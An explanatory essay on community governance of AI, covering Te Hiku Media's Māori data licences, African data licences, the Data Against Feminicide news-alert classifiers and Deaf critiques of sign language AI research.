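Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga Licenses set the terms on which other people may use its data and tools. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. Under these licences, Te Hiku is the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of the recordings entrusted to it, not their owner. It looks after them on behalf of the people they came from and must manage them by *tikanga*, Māori custom.

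The terms differ between tools. The main licences are the one for the data itself, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* and *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, and the one for Rongo, a pronunciation app. The API is a connection that lets another company's software send a recording to Te Hiku's computers and get text back. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, listed the uses that the API licence forbids.

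| What the licence covers | Who is the guardian | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and other data | Te Hiku | Ask for access. Te Hiku decides by Māori custom. Users must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to and pass any benefit back to the Māori people. |
| The Papa Reo API | Te Hiku for the tools; whoever submits data for that data | Use it after signing a binding agreement. They may not use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori language data, or anything else at odds with Māori data sovereignty. |
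| Kaituhi, the transcription tool | Te Hiku for the tool; whoever uploads a recording for that recording | Transcribe recordings and share them within their own organisation. They may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. |
| Rongo, the pronunciation app | Te Hiku, for recordings that users share | Practise their pronunciation. Te Hiku may improve its own models with the recordings they share. |

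Two of these clauses give some power to people outside Te Hiku. A tribe that sends its own archive through the API remains the guardian of that archive and decides by its own customs whether Te Hiku may use the recordings to improve the service. But someone who shares a recording through Rongo hands its guardianship to Te Hiku. The licences are also "living" documents, which Te Hiku can change as it sees fit. Te Hiku holds the copyright to their wording, and others need its approval to reuse it.

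Software developers might object that Te Hiku built its first model on open-source code and now refuses to share in return. The reason given in the licences is that most Māori do not have the computers or engineers to profit from something that is free to all, so open release would mostly help companies that do. Māori lack those resources because of colonisation, and Te Hiku Media describes open access to its data as allowing Māori to be colonised again, digitally. This argument is strong for recordings of speech but weaker for a finished tool, because a free program on a phone could help a Māori family that has no engineers.

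Te Hiku acknowledges a related danger in its own history: communities that have seen outsiders exploit their knowledge may lock it away so thoroughly that their own descendants cannot learn it. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a language tool has to be on everybody's phone to do much good. Jones and Mahelona accepted that they would one day need to work with the big technology companies, and wrote the data licence partly to have terms ready.

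So far Te Hiku has mostly turned outsiders away. It does not release its Māori data openly, and Jones said it had let data scientists go because they "just want access to our data". When Duolingo, the language-learning company, and other firms worked with Māori speakers to acquire recordings, Jones objected that the people who had beaten the language out of Māori mouths would now sell it back as a service. In 2023 the station said it could not answer every enquiry about the licence and would put Indigenous communities and their supporters first. When it does cooperate, it sets limits, as in a project RNZ announced with Te Hiku, where nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as the parties have agreed.

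It is less clear that a court would enforce the licences. In 2022 only Te Hiku had used the data licence, and there were doubts about whether it could be enforced. A court is more likely to enforce the API agreement because users sign it. The models also stay on Te Hiku's computers, so the station should not need to go to court to cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Neither kind of protection works against someone who never asked for access.

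### What the licence cannot reach

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a program that transcribes speech in many languages. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, Chandran (2023) reported that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its competition.

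Te Hiku's staff responded on the Papa Reo project's blog. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that a single model for so many languages was a remarkable piece of engineering, but they objected to how OpenAI had obtained the Māori speech. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted their main questions about where OpenAI had got the data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from it and release that to everyone.

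The last question matters because OpenAI made the model public. Te Hiku can withdraw its own program, but even OpenAI cannot recall every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. To remove the Māori speech, OpenAI would have to retrain the model, and people could keep using the old one.

In *Māori language governance & removal*, posted on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori to settle how their data could be used, and that it retrain Whisper without the Māori language. A reply correctly pointed out that the request was on the page for an English-only version and that the multilingual version was elsewhere on the site. This did not advance the request, because no rule obliged anyone to act on it.

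According to Best of AI's automated summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku's engineers also trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English and got much lower error rates, but decided not to use such a model in production. If the summary is right, Te Hiku gave up a useful tool because of where the data had come from, though its decision does not bind other developers.

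New Zealand law gives the community little help. Kukutai noted in 2024 that the country had no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act did not recognise group privacy. She thought the best defence might be Māori communities themselves. But the best public recordings of a language are often those its own broadcasters have put online for learners, and a station that exists to spread the language cannot protect it by withholding them.

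Telkom University's article reports that by 2026, ChatGPT and Claude could answer questions in fluent standard Māori. They had learned from texts and recordings made by Māori communities and academics, who had not given permission for this use. People learning the language may welcome this, but Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, sees a loss because foreign companies gain more control over how Māori knowledge passes between people.

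### Two voices with Google's help

Keegan led the next project to test who should control a Māori speech system. The system turns text into speech, the reverse of Te Hiku's task, in the dialect of the Waikato and Maniapoto tribes. Google funded part of the project through a substantial gift for work on responsible Māori language technology. In the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), Keegan recalled that the gift began with an unexpected email. Google attached no conditions and claimed no share in the result.

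The money paid for Kingsley Eng, a master's student, to build the system and for Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, to be its voice. Katipa recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, far less than the hundreds of hours developers usually recommend. In a listening test, 68 fluent speakers distinguished real clips from artificial ones 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the listeners who made mistakes were Katipa's relatives.

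Keegan has not released the voice to the public. It belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but Keegan argues that by Māori custom it belongs to a larger group, because Katipa's ancestors handed the language down and Katipa must protect it for the grandchildren. In May 2026 Keegan was discussing guardianship of the voice with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. A guardian would take over control from the university. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, had donated a year of computing to run the voice, so the guardian will also need to find funding after that.

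The tribes became involved later in the Waikato project than in Te Hiku's. Keegan is from the region and Katipa consented to every recording, but a university team chose the goal and built the voice before the talks about guardianship had finished. If the tribes take it over, they will get a finished system and the power to switch it off. That would be a high rung on Arnstein's ladder, and it suggests that ownership can be worth having even for people who were not involved at the start.

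Google keeps more control over a separate project, a Google Maps voice that speaks English and pronounces Māori place names correctly. *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) describes its accent as generic New Zealand. Google worked on the voice with Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission. In *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, Rainsford announced for Google that the commission would be the first guardian of the Māori lexicon, and that a group of custodians would later make sure Māori researchers and communities could use the data. The guardianship she described covers the lexicon and would not let the commission remove the voice from Google Maps.

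These projects also differ on who can speak for the language. Te Hiku answers to five tribes in the Far North, but its program transcribes the whole language, and people from all over New Zealand supplied recordings for it. Keegan wants each dialect to have its own models under its own tribe, and argued in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) that the richness of the language lies in its dialects. Google went to a single national commission. *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (RNZ) reports that a trust set up for the national forum of tribal leaders has published its own safeguards for AI that uses Māori data. A company that wants permission could therefore choose the body most likely to grant it. Tribes at least have members, elders and trustees, so people who dislike a decision know where to complain.

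### Masakhane and the African licences

Most language communities have fewer advantages than Māori, who make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population and have a founding treaty to appeal to and public money for broadcasting. The Māori alphabet and sounds are also similar enough to those of English for engineers to adapt English tools. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where the language is related to Māori, started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70 per cent accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings. By contrast, the Makah people on the Pacific coast of North America have around a dozen speakers left, and a single Makah word can mean as much as a whole English sentence.

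Masakhane, the online network of African-language researchers, shows how speakers can do the work without the backing of a tribe or a radio station. In a 2020 paper on the network, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto and colleagues divided translation research into jobs such as writing texts, translating them, training models and judging the results. They argued that African languages were missing from the field because the people who could do these jobs rarely met. Masakhane brought them together online, where a speaker who had never studied machine learning could start from a shared program, get help from other members and train a first translation model.

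Such people could also become authors. The paper has nearly fifty authors and claims that participants without formal training made scientific contributions that trained researchers could not have made alone. Speakers judged the output for about a third of the languages, and in Namibia one participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. Authorship is more credit than data workers usually get. At Te Hiku, the competition's 2,500 readers supplied the speech, but staff wrote the papers.

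Te Hiku does better than Masakhane on ownership. Masakhane's members published openly because they wanted other Africans to build on their work and had few other ways of reaching them, but this left outside companies free to profit from the work. The members controlled their methods but did not control the texts they needed. Many of the network's early models relied on a collection of texts translated by Jehovah's Witnesses, which later became unavailable for copyright reasons.

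African researchers have since written licences whose terms depend on where the user is. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, from a law group at the University of Pretoria, users in Africa and other developing countries may use a dataset much as they would under an open licence, while users elsewhere have to give something back to the community it came from. The Esethu framework, published in 2025 with a collection of recorded isiXhosa speech from South Africa, similarly lets African developers use the data freely, while outside companies are asked to contribute money for more recordings.

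These rules are easier to apply than Te Hiku's, because users can tell from the terms which group they fall into and a small office doesn't have to judge every request. But geography is only a rough guide to who belongs to a language community. A company in Lagos could profit from Igbo recordings on the easier terms, and an Igbo speaker in London might have to accept the stricter ones. Te Hiku can ask users what they intend to do, which is slower but closer to what the speakers care about.

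Mozilla's Common Voice project collects voice recordings in many languages. Anyone could download them for any purpose, but in 2021 the project began to explore a licence closer to Te Hiku's for communities that wanted more control. Kathleen Siminyu, who worked on the project, hoped that people who contributed recordings would get a say in how others used them.

A community can have a say only if somebody is able to exercise it on the community's behalf. Masakhane's members voted on their agendas, but no speakers of Yoruba or Damara elected them, and people with an internet connection, a common working language and spare time were the most likely to join. Where a language has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, there may be no organisation that could sign a licence for them. The African licences partly avoid this problem by setting the community's share in advance, but someone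 must still receive the money and decide how to spend it.

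## Tools for activists who record killings of women: a university partnership

Few groups that record killings of women could hire engineers as Te Hiku did. Much of their work is unpaid, and most keep their records in spreadsheets. Data Against Feminicide, a partnership between such groups and university researchers, started building software for them around 2020. Four people lead it: Catherine D'Ignazio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isadora Cruxên of Queen Mary University of London, Silvana Fumega, a consultant in Argentina, and Helena Suárez Val, an activist who has recorded killings in Uruguay since 2015.

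Feminicide is the killing of women for reasons connected with their gender. Feminists writing in English called it "femicide". Latin American activists and scholars changed the word to *feminicidio* to include states' neglect of such violence or complicity in it. *Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) cites a United Nations estimate of 87,000 intentional killings of women in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of them by partners or relatives.

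Official counts of gender-related killings of women are often incomplete because police record many of these deaths simply as homicides, and some legal definitions cover only killings by a partner. In Brazil, the Uma por Uma project documented dozens more gender-related killings than the authorities had classified as feminicides. Activists fill such gaps with their own counts, mostly from news reports.

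### The work before any software

Between June and August 2020, D'Ignazio and colleagues interviewed 15 people from ten of these projects, in six countries. The interviews lasted 77 to 115 minutes and covered how activists find cases, record them and remember the dead.

Finding cases takes skill. Suárez Val's search query combines many words for killing with many words for women, including "man dressed as a woman", because newspapers often describe murdered trans women that way. Activists then read through the results, many of which are about other countries or other kinds of death. Some had tried Google Alerts, which emails new search results, but it sent them duplicates and irrelevant stories. It also found little from small local newspapers. At least two activists had given up on automated alerts.

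Recording a case means copying details from articles into a database, one field at a time. The Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous women, notes whether a woman was killed within 50 miles of a mine, oilfield or other extractive industry. Whenever it adds a field, someone has to go back through 4,000 earlier cases. Many activists also search for photographs of the women alive, or write about who they were. The Bolivian project Cuántas Más put one woman's favourite mariachi song on her page because she had played in a mariachi band.

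Everyone interviewed described the work as emotionally difficult. Raisa Valda of Cuántas Más said it was hard to read ten cases and separate each one into a name, an age and the circumstances of the death. Nerea Novo, who runs a count in Spain, recalled breaking down in tears. But the activists did not see the work only as a burden. One woman cried when she learned that the Sovereign Bodies Institute would list her mother, who had always felt that she did not matter.

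### What the activists did not want automated

The activists had set the larger goal of counting the deaths years before the researchers arrived, but the researchers brought the idea of using AI. In August 2020, while the interviews were still going on, the team's *Feminicide & machine learning* already described the project's aim as partly automating the detection of cases.

The activists changed what the AI would do. D'Ignazio recalled in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the team had imagined a system that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database by itself. The activists refused because they saw themselves as witnesses and reading the cases as part of that role. Keeping people in charge was also practical, because activists and lawmakers define feminicide in different ways and an automatic system would have had to apply one definition for everyone.

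Reading irrelevant articles and repeated coverage of the same death wore activists out needlessly. The team therefore designed software to suggest articles and group them by case, and left activists to decide what counted as feminicide. Two groups were the main design partners. They and the researchers came up with a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article, and an email service that sends each group new articles.

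### How the alerts work

The email service needed a classifier, a program that would identify articles likely to report a feminicide. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes how the team trained it. One of the design partners supplied a search query, then worked with the researchers to label articles as relevant or irrelevant. Other groups from the interviews sent more examples. The team trained the first English and Spanish models on about 400 labelled articles each.

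The team tested a model on 74 articles not used in training, and it classified 60 of them (81 per cent) correctly. Its recall, the share of relevant articles that it found, was 93 per cent. It therefore missed few relevant articles, and most of its 14 mistakes must have been false alarms. That is a sensible balance for people who fear overlooking a death, although each false alarm may be another violent story to read. The test was also too small to show how many false alarms would reach a group whose search matched thousands of stories a day.

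Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, set out the steps from a news story to an email:

1. A group writes its own search terms and chooses a region and a language.
2. Every day the system looks for matching stories in Media Cloud, an academic archive that follows more than 60,000 news sources, and in two commercial services.
3. The classifier gives each story a score between 0 and 1, and the system keeps those above a threshold, normally 0.75.
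4. Other software picks out people's names, ages and dates, and uses them to group stories that seem to be about the same event.
5. The group receives an email with links to the stories.

For Women Count USA, run by Texas school nurse Dawn Wilcox, the search matched about 15,000 stories a day. The classifier kept fewer than 1 per cent of them, which still left around 140. For MuMaLá, a group in Argentina, it kept 9 per cent of about 800 stories a day. By 2022 the service had helped 26 groups set up projects and was processing around 100,000 stories a day.

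### Killings of Black and Indigenous women

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in the spring of 2021, three in Latin America and four in the United States. They filled in weekly surveys and met the researchers during and after the trial. One survey question asked how far they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing that week, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Dogan reported these averages:

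| What the group recorded | Average score |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls (one US group) | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in encounters with police (one US group) | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women (one US group) | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a country or region (four groups) | 3.86 |

The groups that recorded all feminicides found several new cases a week. Wilcox reported 38 in one week, from sources she had never seen. The three groups that recorded killings of Black or Indigenous women sometimes got no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the tool slowed their work. Their three scores all fell below the midpoint of the scale, but each comes from a single group, so the small differences between them mean little.

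Dogan offered several explanations. The training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, and the search query may have missed such articles. Journalists also write about these victims differently, or not at all. Bhargava and colleagues added that articles often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and misgender trans women, so the words a classifier would need are missing or wrong.

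The activists could have predicted much of this. In interviews in 2020, two of the projects, one on Indigenous women and one on Black women killed by police, said they used news only as a supplement because the coverage was so poor. They relied on families, court records, social media and public information requests. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledged that their partners already knew about the problem. The groups had joined early enough to warn the researchers, but the first English model was still a general one that suited the groups with the broadest searches.

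After the trial, the team returned to the data with two of the US groups, one focused on Indigenous women and the other on Black women killed by police. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes rounds of labelling aimed at the models' weak points, and models built for particular groups of victims instead of the statistical majority. The team judged the new models partly by quantitative measures and partly by whether activists found the results relevant.

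For killings by police, the new classifier had two parts. The first learned from all the articles to recognise police violence. The second learned only from articles about police violence, to separate feminicides from other cases. A story had to score well on both to reach the group. This may have worked better because reporters who omit a woman's race are less likely to omit that the police killed her. Bhargava and colleagues reported that, in early evaluations, a much higher share of the articles from the specialised models was relevant, but they gave no figure.

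Retraining could not add articles that were never written or that the system could not collect. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish on Facebook, through text-message groups or as PDF files, and the system could not collect from any of these. Dogan concluded that participatory methods "cannot fully mitigate" the failure of AI for people who face several kinds of discrimination at once. The case supports this, but it also shows a benefit of participation. The model did well on the 74 test articles, but the researchers learned who it was failing because they had asked each group separately every week.

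### What the activists control and what the universities control

The activists control their own records. According to Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention*, an account of the project for an arts and technology prize, Data Against Feminicide does not collect or combine the groups' data. Each group can therefore decide who sees its database, and it keeps its records if it cancels the alerts. The Sovereign Bodies Institute has turned down requests from police in the United States and Canada, and Cuántas Más took its map offline after realising it might stigmatise parts of Bolivia.

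The universities control most of the rest. The research team at MIT and Northeastern University owns the servers and maintains the software. D'Ignazio and Fumega raised the money for the interview study, and the US National Science Foundation has since funded the project. Groups can change their own search terms but have to ask the team to fix faults or add news sources.

Their dependence became obvious in late 2021, when Media Cloud broke down and the alerts delivered almost nothing for more than three months. Many groups stopped using them. Bhargava and colleagues wrote that such a failure has ethical consequences when a project depends on community partnerships, and that housing the system in universities left open questions of ownership and governance.

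Any group can leave, but only the universities can end the service for everyone. The activists might lose a system they rely on if a grant runs out, whereas the worry for most AI projects is that a community cannot stop a system it dislikes. In *Catherine D'Ignazio, Counting Feminicide*, a largely admiring review of D'Ignazio's 2024 book about this work, Yuce (2026) asks how such tools can outlast academic funding and whether they can grow without creating a hierarchy.

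In *Counting Feminicide*, D'Ignazio argues that data work should help communities first to heal and then to work towards ending the violence. By that standard, better alerts are a small contribution. Suresh and colleagues also warn that any technology meant to record or eliminate gender-related violence has built-in limits.

Authorship was shared, but unevenly. Suárez Val is an author of the interview study and several other papers, and nearly all the activists interviewed appear under their own names, at their request. But Suresh and colleagues' paper on the models has nine authors, and none of them is Suárez Val or another interviewee. Masakhane went further by including people who translated texts and judged translations as authors.

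### New languages and new workshops

Since 2023 the project has worked with five Brazilian organisations on labelling and testing models, and has started a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. The alerts now work in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Swahili. In its user guide, Data Against Feminicide warns that the English, Spanish and Portuguese classifiers learned mostly from news in the Americas and may miss forms of feminicide that are more common elsewhere. Northeastern University's counterdata network offers the same kind of tool to groups that record mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the prosecution of pregnant women.

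The newest work concerns how journalists report feminicide. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries helped label news articles for harmful practices, such as blaming the victim, and for good ones, such as explaining the wider pattern of violence. The alert system supplied the first articles. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) report in *Reimagining Data Work* that the team wanted to learn whether AI could help with such reporting, and left open whether it should be used at all. Participants suggested many possible tools but also listed their fears about them.

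The participants changed the categories that the researchers had drafted. They extended the labelling to photographs and to the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer. In the Spanish workshop, participants pointed out that a phrase like "machete blows" can mark the people in a story as poor, so the team widened a category about portraying people as outsiders.

A single set of categories for everyone proved impractical. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, which Spanish speakers took to mean *crimen pasional*, a term long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether articles should give the exact location of a crime. The team held separate workshops in Spanish and English and, rather than taking a majority vote, looked for what Gao and colleagues call "tactical consensus", a working agreement for one setting. The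 Spanish speakers, who came mostly from Latin America, reached agreement more easily than the English-speaking group, whose members came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya.

Participants had less influence over pay. The first workshop was unpaid, and later ones paid $60, or $100 to people who led a discussion group. The 28 people who went on labelling in their own time received $40 plus up to $150 more, depending on how many articles they finished. The researchers considered asking participants how to set these amounts but decided against it, because budgets and university payment rules left little to decide. This avoided a token consultation, but it also meant that the people doing the labelling had no say in their pay.

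## Sign language AI: research goals set without Deaf people

The activists who count killings of women had chosen their goal years before any engineer offered to help. In research on sign language AI, engineers usually chose the goal first. Most of them were hearing people who did not sign, and they took the problem to be communication between deaf people and everyone else. Deaf people often joined late, if at all, when that choice had already shaped the data and the measure of success. (Many writers use "Deaf" for people who belong to a signing community and its culture, and "deaf" for people who cannot hear.)

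There are more than 200 sign languages, each with its own vocabulary and grammar. American Sign Language (ASL) is as separate a language from English as Spanish is. Signers use their hands, face, head and torso at the same time. Raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question, and the ASL signs for "late" and "not yet" differ only in facial expression. Most sign languages have no widely used written form, so Deaf people who read and write usually do so in another language.

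### Gloves that speak

In 2016 two undergraduates at the University of Washington, Navid Azodi and Thomas Pryor, won a $10,000 prize for SignAloud, a pair of gloves meant to turn ASL into speech. Sensors sent the position and movement of each hand to a computer, which looked for a matching word or phrase and played it through a speaker. The university's announcement quoted Azodi calling the gloves a "bridge" between ASL signers and the rest of the world, but mentioned no Deaf partner (University of Washington, 2016).

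The demonstration video spread quickly online. In The Daily Dot, a Deaf writer objected that such devices usually greatly inconvenience Deaf people and almost never work well. Gloves cannot record a face, so even perfect sensors would have missed the difference between "late" and "not yet". SignAloud also required the Deaf person to wear the equipment but did not translate the hearing person's reply into signs. In *Deaf in AI*, the deaf scholar De Meulder (2025) argued that such a one-way design implies that deaf people are not worth talking to. Azodi later agreed that it was not a hearing person's job to decide what is accessible to Deaf people.

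Gloves probably win prizes and press coverage because a short film shows what they are for, and most viewers cannot tell whether the signing makes sense. Recognising single signs appeals to engineers because it is a familiar image-recognition task and easy to score. The program gets a short clip and picks one word from a list. But it can do this without any information about how signers build sentences.

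A narrow task can still be useful if nobody mistakes it for translation. TensorFlow (2023), a Google software project, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for recognising fingerspelling, in which handshapes stand for letters. Signers use fingerspelling for names, addresses and phone numbers, which people often have to enter on a phone.

### A review of 101 papers

*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder et al., 2024), by five deaf or hard-of-hearing researchers, examined the choices the field was making as a whole. The researchers searched an online archive of computer science papers for "sign language" and found 222 papers from January 2021 to November 2023. They kept the 137 about models that take signing as input, excluding work on generating signs, reviews, theses and papers not in English. They then removed 26 unpublished papers from 2021 and 2022 and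 ten others that did not fit, which left 101.

Two people coded each of the remaining 101 papers, and a third settled disagreements. They recorded how the authors justified the work, whose signing was in the data, what labels the model had to produce, and whether the model built on an earlier one.

| Choice | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Motivation | 64 papers mainly aimed to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. |
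| Type of signing | 60 papers used continuous signing, 26 isolated signs, 3 both, and 11 fingerspelling. |
| Datasets | The papers drew on 43 public datasets. In 16 of them all the signers were deaf or hard of hearing, in 3 all were interpreters, and 11 had a mixture. For 12, the makers did not disclose who the signers were. |
| Labels | 51 papers used glosses, written words that stand for signs. Another 18 went straight from signing to sentences in a spoken language. |
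| Modelling | 34 papers reduced the signer to a set of points on the body. 59 used images or video, and 42 of those started from a model trained on other material. In 24 cases that material contained no signing at all. |

Desai and colleagues acknowledged that deaf people face communication barriers, but objected that most of these papers described the barriers badly, for example as the lack of a shared language. Deaf and hearing people often share a language, such as written English, but the deaf person can't hear it spoken. Desai and colleagues also thought that the focus on a single account of access had led researchers to neglect other reasons to study signing.

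Their criticism of glosses is easier to check. Linguists write glosses beside a video as an aid, but many of the AI papers treated them as the translation. In one widely used dataset, two different ASL signs, for "present" (a gift) and "present" (now), share a label. "Dorm" and "dormitory" are separate labels for one sign, so a program could recognise that sign correctly and still be marked wrong.

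The review is good evidence that the field had settled on a few defaults, at least in work on recognising signs, but weaker evidence of why. The reviewers blamed the dominance of hearing researchers who do not sign, but they did not code whether each paper's authors were deaf or hearing. Convenience may also explain some of these choices, and it can influence Deaf researchers too. Two of the reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, a dataset they criticised for asking contributors to copy another person's sign instead of giving their own.

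### How interpreters became the standard signers

Researchers who aim to translate between signing and speech need many hours of signing matched with spoken or written sentences. Television broadcasts with an on-screen interpreter supply both. Three datasets made from such broadcasts became standard tests, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them.

Most interpreters are hearing people, and many learned to sign relatively late. On television they also have to listen to one language while producing another, so their signing differs from a conversation between Deaf people. Desai and colleagues cited research in which Deaf viewers had trouble understanding the interpreters in broadcasts that engineers used as data. When an interpreter leaves something out or adds an explanation, the subtitles no longer match the signing, which can cause further errors.

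A model trained on this material learns how interpreters sign. If engineers then test it on more clips from the same broadcasts, its score can rise even though no one has tested how well it recognizes a Deaf person's signing at home. When it misreads Deaf users, they have to sign more like interpreters. Desai and colleagues called this "linguistic subordination to technology", and De Meulder pointed out that Deaf people already adjust their signing so that human interpreters can follow it. Adjusting is likely to be hardest for people who use a regional dialect or Black ASL, or whose other disabilities affect how they sign.

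Desai and colleagues did not test a system on Deaf users, so this last step is a prediction. It is plausible because the feminicide alerts were similarly weak on kinds of cases that may have been rare in their training articles.

### What Deaf researchers want instead

Desai and colleagues argue that adding a Deaf person to every team would not be enough. In their experience, hearing researchers often invited them to join after choosing the idea, forming the team and even doing most of the research. There are also too few Deaf researchers for every team, and those who decline an invitation may feel that they are harming their community. Desai and colleagues wanted Deaf people to lead the field's agenda, while hearing colleagues gave up some of the public role, took on the work of making projects accessible, and helped to train Deaf researchers.

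The reviewers were wary of their own proposal because teams had already made tokenistic claims of Deaf leadership. Leadership could also go to the Deaf people who already have the most influence, and the reviewers counted their own education as this kind of privilege.

Deaf leaders might choose tasks other than translation into English, such as building models that help linguists study the handshapes and movements that make up signs, or variation between signers. USC Viterbi's *New Language Technologies for American Sign Language* (2025) describes a project that mapped how the appearance of ASL signs relates to their meaning. For example, the curved hand in the sign for "cup" shows the cup's shape. The team included native signers, and one of its researchers, Kezar, later moved to Gallaudet University, whose students are mainly deaf.

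Another demand is for control over video. Signing videos are harder to anonymise than hospital records, because blurring a signer's face also removes part of the sentence. In an April 2025 discussion paper, the British Deaf Association called for developers to use videos of British Sign Language only with the full, informed consent of the people in them. It also called for protection for translators whose likeness a company uses for an artificial signer, and asked how profits could return to the community. It wrote that Deaf signers should be "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" in all matters relating to their language. The association accepted that no community fully owns its language in law, so it appealed to moral authority, whereas the Māori station Te Hiku writes its conditions into licences.

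Deaf researchers do not fully agree on whose signing should be in the data. *ASL and AI tools*, a statement by Gallaudet University's linguistics department, advises against training models on new signers or hearing interpreters and prefers people who grew up with the language. But about 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign late or never. Desai and colleagues warned that a dataset without late learners will produce tools that exclude them. The linguist Julie Hochgesang contributed to both texts. Their positions are easier to reconcile if "new signers" mainly means hearing students, whose homework videos the Gallaudet statement mentions, but a developer would still have to decide whether to include deaf adults who learned to sign at twenty.

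### Support with conditions

Disability activists took up the slogan "nothing about us without us" in the 1990s to protest against governments and charities that made decisions for them. The American activist James Charlton heard it from disability leaders in South Africa and made it the title of his 1998 book. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Bragg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed deaf people in several parts of the world about what they think of sign language technology. All four authors are hearing, and they acknowledged that this influenced the work.

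Of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who answered, 21 said developers should build such technology and one said they should not. The other 11 chose "other", often because their answer depended on who was in charge. One wrote, "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step, I will say yes". Among all 42 respondents, including nine hearing people, the two most common worries were that hearing people would make the money and that few deaf people were leading or contributing. The sample is small and came largely through online groups, so these figures do not describe deaf people in general. The responses do show that people can want the technology and still distrust the way researchers develop it.

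One argument for imperfect tools is that interpreters are in short supply. Tran, Ladner and Bragg noted in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* that automatic translation could help when no human interpreter is available. One respondent to Atwell and colleagues recalled that automatic captions had made YouTube accessible despite their flaws, and expected the same from machine signing.

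Some Deaf people would also be glad to depend less on interpreters. A deaf professional told De Meulder that AI might finally free them from the interpreting system, with its logistics and loss of privacy, but that saying so publicly "would cause a storm". De Meulder understood the attraction, since an app is available at any hour and could spare someone from having an interpreter in the room at a medical appointment. But people with good written English and a new phone would benefit most, and governments might then cut interpreting for everyone else.

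Video remote interpreting, which connects a patient to an interpreter on a screen, is a precedent for this fear. Deaf people objected to its use in hospitals, yet health care providers now accept it in some medical situations. One of Atwell and colleagues' respondents described a friend with cancer who was expected to watch the screen while in extreme pain. *Ethical Framework on AI and Sign Language* (Venade, 2025), written for the European Union of the Deaf, sets out the principle that AI should complement interpreters and not replace them.

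### SignGPT, SignGemma and a feature for phones

Researchers regret the lack of Deaf colleagues, but funders still pay for large projects that no Deaf person leads. In January 2025 a British team announced SignGPT, an £8.45 million project to translate between English and British Sign Language and to build what it hoped would be the largest sign language dataset in the world. De Meulder observed that all its principal investigators were hearing academics and that its data included interpreted signing. She also wrote that "co-creation" often helps a team win funding but then amounts to user studies, which some participants regard as participation-washing.

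In May 2025, Google announced SignGemma, a model for translating ASL into English text. Slator's *Google Invites Feedback for SignGemma, a New AI Sign Language Translation Model* reported that Google had opened a form for people who wanted to test the model and comment on it, and that it planned to release the model by the end of the year. The model already existed when Google asked for this feedback. *Sign Language AI and SignGemma* (2025), by the Australian organisation Deaf Connect, described Deaf reactions as mixed. Late that year, a researcher asked on Google's developer forum where to find the model, and the reply gave no date (Wissam, 2025, *SignGemma Availability*).

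Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology* describes a two-day meeting in April 2026 where Deaf people could question technology companies directly. Most of the 220 people there were Deaf, and teams from Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. The organisers held no parallel sessions, so engineers could not choose a technical session over one where Deaf speakers discussed ethics. The university reported opportunities for partnerships with industry, but no commitments by the companies.

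In August 2026, Google released a different system, SL2T, which lets people sign to a Pixel 11 phone wherever they would normally type (Google DeepMind, *Putting sign language AI into users' hands*, 2026). They can search the web, write a message or answer someone in a conversation. The aim is wider than helping hearing people understand Deaf people, because a Deaf user can also use the phone alone without writing in English.

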